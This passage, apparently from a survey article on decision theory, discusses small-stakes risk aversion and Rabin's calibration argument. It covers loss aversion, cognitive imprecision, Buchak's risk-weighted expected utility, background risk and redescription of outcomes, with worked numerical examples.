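Rabin's explanation was loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss from a reference point more weight than an equal gain. Suppose a person gives losses twice the weight of gains and otherwise values money in proportion to its amount. A $10 loss then outweighs an $11 gain, so she refuses the small bet at every level of wealth. But she accepts any even-chance bet in which the gain is more than twice the loss, such as a bet to lose $1,000 or gain $2,500.

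Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this explanation on 77 students in Rotterdam, most of them studying finance. Two randomly selected students in each session played one of their choices for real money. Eighty-eight percent of the students refused an even chance of losing €10 or gaining €11.

The main rival explanation was probability weighting. A person who gives the better result of an even chance a weight below 10/21, or about 0.476, refuses the bet even if every euro is worth the same to her. The researchers therefore measured the probability at which each student gave the better result a weight of one half. The average was 63%. They then offered the €10/€11 bet again, with each student's own figure as the chance of winning, and 74% still refused.

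That correction assumed that people weight probabilities in the same way for gains and losses. Prospect theory, an account of how people choose by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, allows the weighting to differ. When the researchers took this into account, the chance that balanced the weights averaged 52%, not significantly different from 50%. Of the students, 87% refused the adjusted bet. The researchers concluded that probability weighting plays no part in Rabin's paradox. They also found that the students' utility for gains was close to a straight line and that losses counted about twice as much as gains.

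They then described a single choice in two ways. In one version, a student received €11 and chose between keeping it and taking a gamble that would lose her €10 or win her another €11. In the other, she received €1 and chose between a further €10 and a gamble on €0 or €21. Either way, the safe option left her €11 richer and the gamble left her either €1 or €22 richer. The share of students who chose the safe option was 78% in the first version and 62% in the second. A theory in which only final wealth matters cannot explain the difference.

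Loss aversion does less to explain Hansson's $7 example, where neither option involves a loss. The second version of the Rotterdam choice has the same form, but students gave up less by choosing certainty. 62% of them still chose the safe option, though this majority was not statistically significant. Bleichrodt and colleagues had expected some caution here and attribute it to probability weighting. Their finding that probability weighting plays no part therefore applies to bets with a possible loss, not to choices like Hansson's.

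Gelman makes the same objection about his own example, where every outcome is a gain. He allows that people may first count the sure sum as theirs and then treat the worse outcome as a loss, but he thinks they are more probably following a rule of caution that makes sense for large sums and extending it to sums of $10 or $20. Radford Neal, commenting on the post, suggested that people might refuse to risk $10 for a practical reason, since losing it could leave them without cash for lunch and force them to go to the bank. Gelman replied that he had made every outcome a gain to exclude such reasons.

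### Imprecise judgement

*Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2020) offers a more recent explanation that does not depend on losses. People's choices between gambles are partly random as well as cautious, and the paper traces both features to imprecise mental representations of the options. For example, someone with only a rough sense of a $21 prize does well to adjust her estimate towards the sums she usually deals with. She will then tend to underestimate large prizes, and may prefer the $7 even though she values every dollar equally. On this account, her caution is a kind of perceptual bias, but it results from the best rule available to someone who perceives amounts imprecisely.

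In a 2022 paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for various lotteries. The size of the stakes affected how cautious people were and whether they were cautious or risk-seeking. For a given probability of winning, the logarithm of the price they offered rose linearly with the logarithm of the prize.

If small-stakes caution is a bias in judgement, the calibration argument still refutes concave utility as an explanation of it, but expected utility could remain the standard for rational choice. Gelman takes this position in the 2014 post, where he calls utility theory "an excellent normative model" and says that everyday caution about small sums makes no financial sense. In its title, he compares economists who explain such caution by a sharply curved utility function to someone who sees a man urinating on his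 own shoes and concludes that he likes them wet instead of suspecting bad aim.

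## Risk-weighted theories and the use they make of the argument

Unlike Gelman, Buchak thinks that caution about small sums can be rational and that expected-utility theory has left something out. In her view, people must decide how much they want each outcome, how probable each outcome is, and how far to accept a risk of something worse for a chance of something better. Expected-utility theory settles the third question the same way for everyone, by requiring them to choose the option with the highest average utility. Buchak argues that rational people may settle it differently.

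### The risk function

Consider a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The gambler gets $1 for certain, has a ½ chance of at least $1 more, and has a ¼ chance of a further $2. The expected utility is therefore

u(1) + ½[u(2) − u(1)] + ¼[u(4) − u(2)].

Buchak replaces each probability in this sum with a decision weight, using a risk function r that turns the probability of doing at least so well into a weight. Let x₁ be the worst outcome and xₙ the best, and let Pⱼ be the probability of getting xⱼ or something better. The risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of the gamble is then

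REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious function is r(p) = p². If utility equals the number of dollars, the gamble above is worth 1 + ¼ + 2/16, or about $1.38, under this function, although it pays $2 on average.

Bob, who enjoys the second $50 as much as the first but wants a guarantee, can now have linear utility and r(p) = p². He values the coin-flip between $0 and $100 at $25, so he takes the certain $50. Alice, who needs exactly $50 for her bus ticket, can have r(p) = p and a utility function that is flat above $50. She and Bob choose differently between $40 for certain and a coin-flip between $0 and $60. Alice flips the coin because $40 will not buy the ticket, while Bob values this coin-flip at $15 and takes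 the $40.

Economists had used the same formula since the 1980s. John Quiggin proposed it in 1982 for gambles with known probabilities, and in 1987 Menahem Yaari studied the case of linear utility, where the weights account for all of a person's caution. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed a related theory that attaches weights directly to events, without probabilities. Buchak objects that none of these theories can separate what a person believes from how cautious she is. In REU, preferences that meet certain conditions determine a person's subjective probabilities and her risk function separately.

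In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, most of which comes from her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak relies on Rabin's theorem against the constructivist, who can give both Alice and Bob concave utility. If most people refuse the small bets but not the large ones, expected-utility theory fails to represent them, whatever utility is supposed to measure. Rabin's theorem needs many preferences as premises, so she adds a paradox that Maurice Allais published in 1953, which needs only two. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. They also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No utility function yields both preferences under expected-utility theory. REU with r(p) = p² yields both if $5 million is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to the person as $1 million.

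Hansson is cited in this literature for two different points. Stefánsson and Bradley cite him for the complaint that caution is not a matter of how much people want the outcomes, while Buchak credits the calibration result to Rabin. Economists cite Hansson for the calibration. Safra and Segal credit him with an earlier version of Rabin's claim, "although without detailed numerical estimates". This understates Hansson's contribution, which includes an example with a threshold of about 40%.

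### The $7 example with linear utility

Suppose that the person in Hansson's example values every dollar equally. She is indifferent between $7 for sure and an even chance of $0 or $21, so at any wealth w

w + 7 = w + r(½) × 21,

and r(½) is ⅓. Her wealth cancels out, so she makes the same choice however rich she is. The wealth-range premise holds, but it no longer forces her utility to flatten.

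One function with the right value at ½ is r(p) = p^1.585. The table compares the smallest prize for which she would give up the $7 with the prize that expected-utility theory requires if she has constant absolute risk aversion.

| Chance of the prize | Weight r(p) | Smallest prize under REU | Smallest prize under expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.333 | $21 | $21 |
| 45% | 0.282 | $25 | $27 |
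| 40% | 0.234 | $30 | $45 |
| 38% | 0.216 | $32 | no prize is enough |
| 30% | 0.148 | $47 | no prize is enough |
| 10% | 0.026 | $269 | no prize is enough |
| 1% | 0.0007 | $10,352 | no prize is enough |

The absurd refusals no longer follow. The figures for low probabilities are only illustrative, because the $7 choice fixes r at one point and many other functions pass through that point.

If utility is linear, any positive chance of winning is acceptable when the prize is large enough. This person would therefore give up a certain $1 million for a 1% chance of $1.5 billion, which few people would do. Buchak can avoid this result because REU also allows utility to be concave. A person's utility might flatten over millions of dollars while the risk function accounts for her caution about $7.

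The risk function must then account for nearly all of the small-stakes caution. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at every level of wealth, and her r(½) is 0.49. Her risk function could explain the refusal on its own only if r(½) were at most 10/21, or about 0.476, so her utility function has to explain the rest. Rabin's reasoning then implies that each $21 she gains cuts the value of a further dollar to at most 94.6% of what it was. After a gain of $2,100, a further dollar would be worth less than half a percent as much to her.

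The Rotterdam experiment is awkward for REU, because most students still refused the bet after Bleichrodt and colleagues had corrected for probability weighting. On REU, only concave utility could explain those refusals, and if the students would have refused at all wealth levels, the absurd conclusions follow again. Loss aversion explains the refusals more easily. Buchak offers REU as a theory of rational choice rather than a description of behaviour, so the result does not refute it, but it does weaken Rabin's bets as evidence for a risk function. Hansson's example suits her purpose better because nobody can lose in it.

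### Background risk

Calibration arguments also work against many of the theories that economists proposed to replace expected utility. Safra and Segal showed this for smooth theories, which rank small changes to any gamble as expected-utility theory would, using a "local" utility function that may differ between gambles. They added assumptions about how a person's caution changes as her prospects improve. Under these assumptions, refusals of a small bet at many wealth levels all constrain the same local function, and their effects compound as they do in Rabin's theorem.

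For example, suppose a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every wealth level in a $40,000 range, even if accepting and refusing both carried an extra 0.2% chance of leaving her at the bottom of the range. Under one such theory, if she is at the top of the range, she must also refuse a bet with a 99.8% chance of gaining $340 million and a 0.2% chance of losing $40,000.

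This proof does not cover REU, which is not smooth at certainty. If an agent's r(½) is ⅓, she gives the losing side of a coin flip a weight of ⅔ however small the stakes are. Arrow's result therefore fails for her, and she would refuse to risk one cent for an even chance of winning 1.9 cents. Safra and Segal note that Yaari's theory can combine caution about small bets with sensible choices about large ones. To test theories of this kind, they turned to background risk, the uncertainty about wealth that a person already has when offered a new gamble.

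Background risk matters because nobody's wealth is certain. Let G(x) be the probability that a person's wealth will exceed x, and let g(x) be the corresponding probability density. An independent bet with a small average payoff m raises G(x) by roughly m·g(x). If her utility is linear and r is smooth, the bet raises her REU by about

m ∫ r′(G(x)) g(x) dx = m[r(1) − r(0)] = m.

A cautious person gives extra weight to cases in which her wealth turns out low and less to cases in which it turns out high, but these weights average exactly 1 over the whole distribution. A small independent bet is as likely to win in the bad cases as in the good ones, so to a first approximation it is worth its expected value to her, whatever her risk function.

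The approximation soon becomes accurate as uncertainty about wealth increases. With linear utility and r(p) = p², Samuelson's bet to win $200 or lose $100 is worth −$25 to a person whose wealth is certain. If her wealth is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $1,000, the bet is worth about $44, close to its average payoff of $50. She accepts it once the standard deviation exceeds about $90. In Hansson's example, she refuses the gamble on $21 if her wealth is certain, but accepts it if the standard deviation is a little over $6.

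Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, proved a theorem that covers every risk function and every increasing utility function. They showed that accepting any independent bet with a positive average payoff gives a person at least as good a chance of reaching every level of wealth as refusing it does, if the background risk is large enough and the probability of extreme losses does not fall off too quickly. Anyone who prefers more money to less, and cares only about the probabilities of different amounts of final wealth, must then accept. For a bet to lose $10 or gain $11, a standard deviation of $200 is enough if wealth follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with thicker tails than the normal one. By the same formula, a standard deviation of about $26 is enough for Hansson's choice.

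Most investors carry far more risk than that. Mu and colleagues point out that $100,000 in an American share index fund has a daily standard deviation of about $1,000. Yet when Barberis, Huang and Thaler earlier surveyed a bank's clients, whose median wealth exceeded $10 million, 71% refused a hypothetical bet to lose $500 or gain $550. Mu and colleagues conclude that people who make such choices consider the bet separately from their other risks, which economists call narrow framing.

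REU cannot explain these refusals if people apply it to their whole wealth. Freeman (2015), in *Calibration without reduction for non-expected utility*, showed that a broad class of theories can accommodate caution about both small and large stakes, even with background risk. This solution requires that people not treat a gamble that resolves in stages as equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall probabilities. Buchak's formula uses only the overall probability of each outcome, so she would have to change the theory to adopt this solution.

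The same difficulty affects Buchak's other main example, Allais's paradox. In *Risk writ large* (2017), Thoma and Weisberg replaced the paradox's fixed prizes with distributions that allow for the other things that might go well or badly in a person's life. On one natural way of setting up the choices, the REU model in Buchak's book came out risk-seeking. Buchak responded in the same journal with *Replies to Commentators* (2017). In a later paper, Thoma and Weisberg maintained that no choice is really safe, since even a guaranteed $1 million leaves a person's other plans uncertain. They added that Buchak accepts that REU applies to a person's situation as a whole.

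### Long series of choices

Future bets have much the same effect as present uncertainty. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma models Samuelson's colleague with linear utility and r(p) = p². One bet is worth −$25 to him and a hundred bets are worth $4,004.56, so REU gives both of the preferences he reported. Two bets are worth −$12.50 and three are worth about $9.38, so he accepts any series of three or more. As the series grows longer, the value per bet approaches the expected value of $50.

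Thoma turns this apparent success for REU into an objection. People often face small risks, such as taking an unreliable train or trying a restaurant of uneven quality. Suppose the colleague is offered one of Samuelson's bets on each of a hundred days. He could plan to accept them all and keep to the plan, which philosophers call resolute choice. Or he could treat each day's choice as new and predict that he will do the same in future. Under the second policy, he reasons back from the last bet to the first and refuses them all. At the outset he would pay up to $4,004.56 for a way to bind himself to accepting them. Many critics of expected utility favour resolute choice because it avoids such costs.

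Thoma also assumes that a choice about part of one's life is rational only if one has reason to think one would make the same choice when considering the whole. A resolute person who considers her whole life will take nearly every favourable small bet. She then behaves almost like an expected-utility maximiser with linear utility, so her choices no longer show the caution that REU was supposed to justify.

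A defender of REU can reply that rationality does not require anyone to consider a whole lifetime of choices at once. If the colleague may consider the bets one at a time, he may refuse them all. Thoma answers that he may then just as well group the bets in threes and accept them all. The same risk function would permit almost any pattern of acceptance and refusal, so it would give him little guidance and would no longer describe a steady trait such as prudence.

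According to Briggs's (2015) review of *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak permits both policies for choices over time and accepts that a bet's value depends on how risky a person's situation already is. This position is consistent, but it makes the single $7 choice weaker evidence about a person's risk function, because the choice also reflects which other risks she had in mind.

### Redescribed outcomes and desires about chances

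The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has defended expected utility by redescribing the outcomes. He argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that REU can, provided that an outcome may include the risk a person took to get it. Winning nothing after turning down a safe $7 might be worse than simply having nothing. In Hansson's example, suppose the gamble carries an unease that the person counts as a cost of $3.50, whichever side the coin lands on. If she otherwise values money in proportion to its amount, the gamble's expected utility is

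½(0 − 3.50) + ½(21 − 3.50) = 7,

and she is indifferent, as Hansson supposed. The cost belongs to this gamble, so nothing follows about the value of her millionth dollar.

Redescription saves the expected-utility formula but gives up the explanation that Hansson attacked, since the person's caution no longer comes from the falling value of money. It also leaves open how much utility her unease may subtract from other gambles. If there is no limit, the theory is compatible with any choice she makes. If the amount always equals the gap between a gamble's average utility and its REU, redescription has reintroduced the risk function under another name. Buchak devotes a chapter of *Risk and Rationality* to redescription and concludes that it fails. But it has one advantage over REU, which is that a person with an uncertain pension could still refuse the small bet, because that uncertainty need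 not remove her unease about a coin-flip.

Stefánsson and Bradley also trace caution to what people want, but they do so by changing the theory of utility. They dispute Buchak's claim that the risk function represents how a person structures the pursuit of her aims, rather than a belief or a desire. Buchak describes desires as attitudes that people try to make the world fit. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that a cautious person who hedges her bets is trying to make the world fit her attitude to risk, because she arranges it so that she gets something tolerable whatever happens. They conclude that this attitude is a desire about how chances are distributed.

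In their theory, which extends Jeffrey's, a person can assign a desirability to a given chance of a prize as well as to the prize itself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires this desirability to rise in proportion to the chance. Without that requirement, the person in Hansson's example can value money linearly and still find a 50% chance of $21 only as desirable as $7. Raising the chance from zero to 50% is then worth $7 to her, and raising it from 50% to 100% is worth $14.

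Stefánsson and Bradley's theory also covers a case that REU cannot. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails and nobody knows which. A person may be equally confident that each will land heads, yet pay more for a $10 bet on the fair one. REU gives both bets the same value, u(0) + r(½)[u(10) − u(0)]. Stefánsson and Bradley can say that she prefers a known even chance to a prospect in which her chance is already either 0 or 1. But this freedom makes their theory harder to calibrate, because a person's desire for a 50% chance of $21 implies nothing about her desire for a 38% chance of a billion dollars unless some further principle connects the two.
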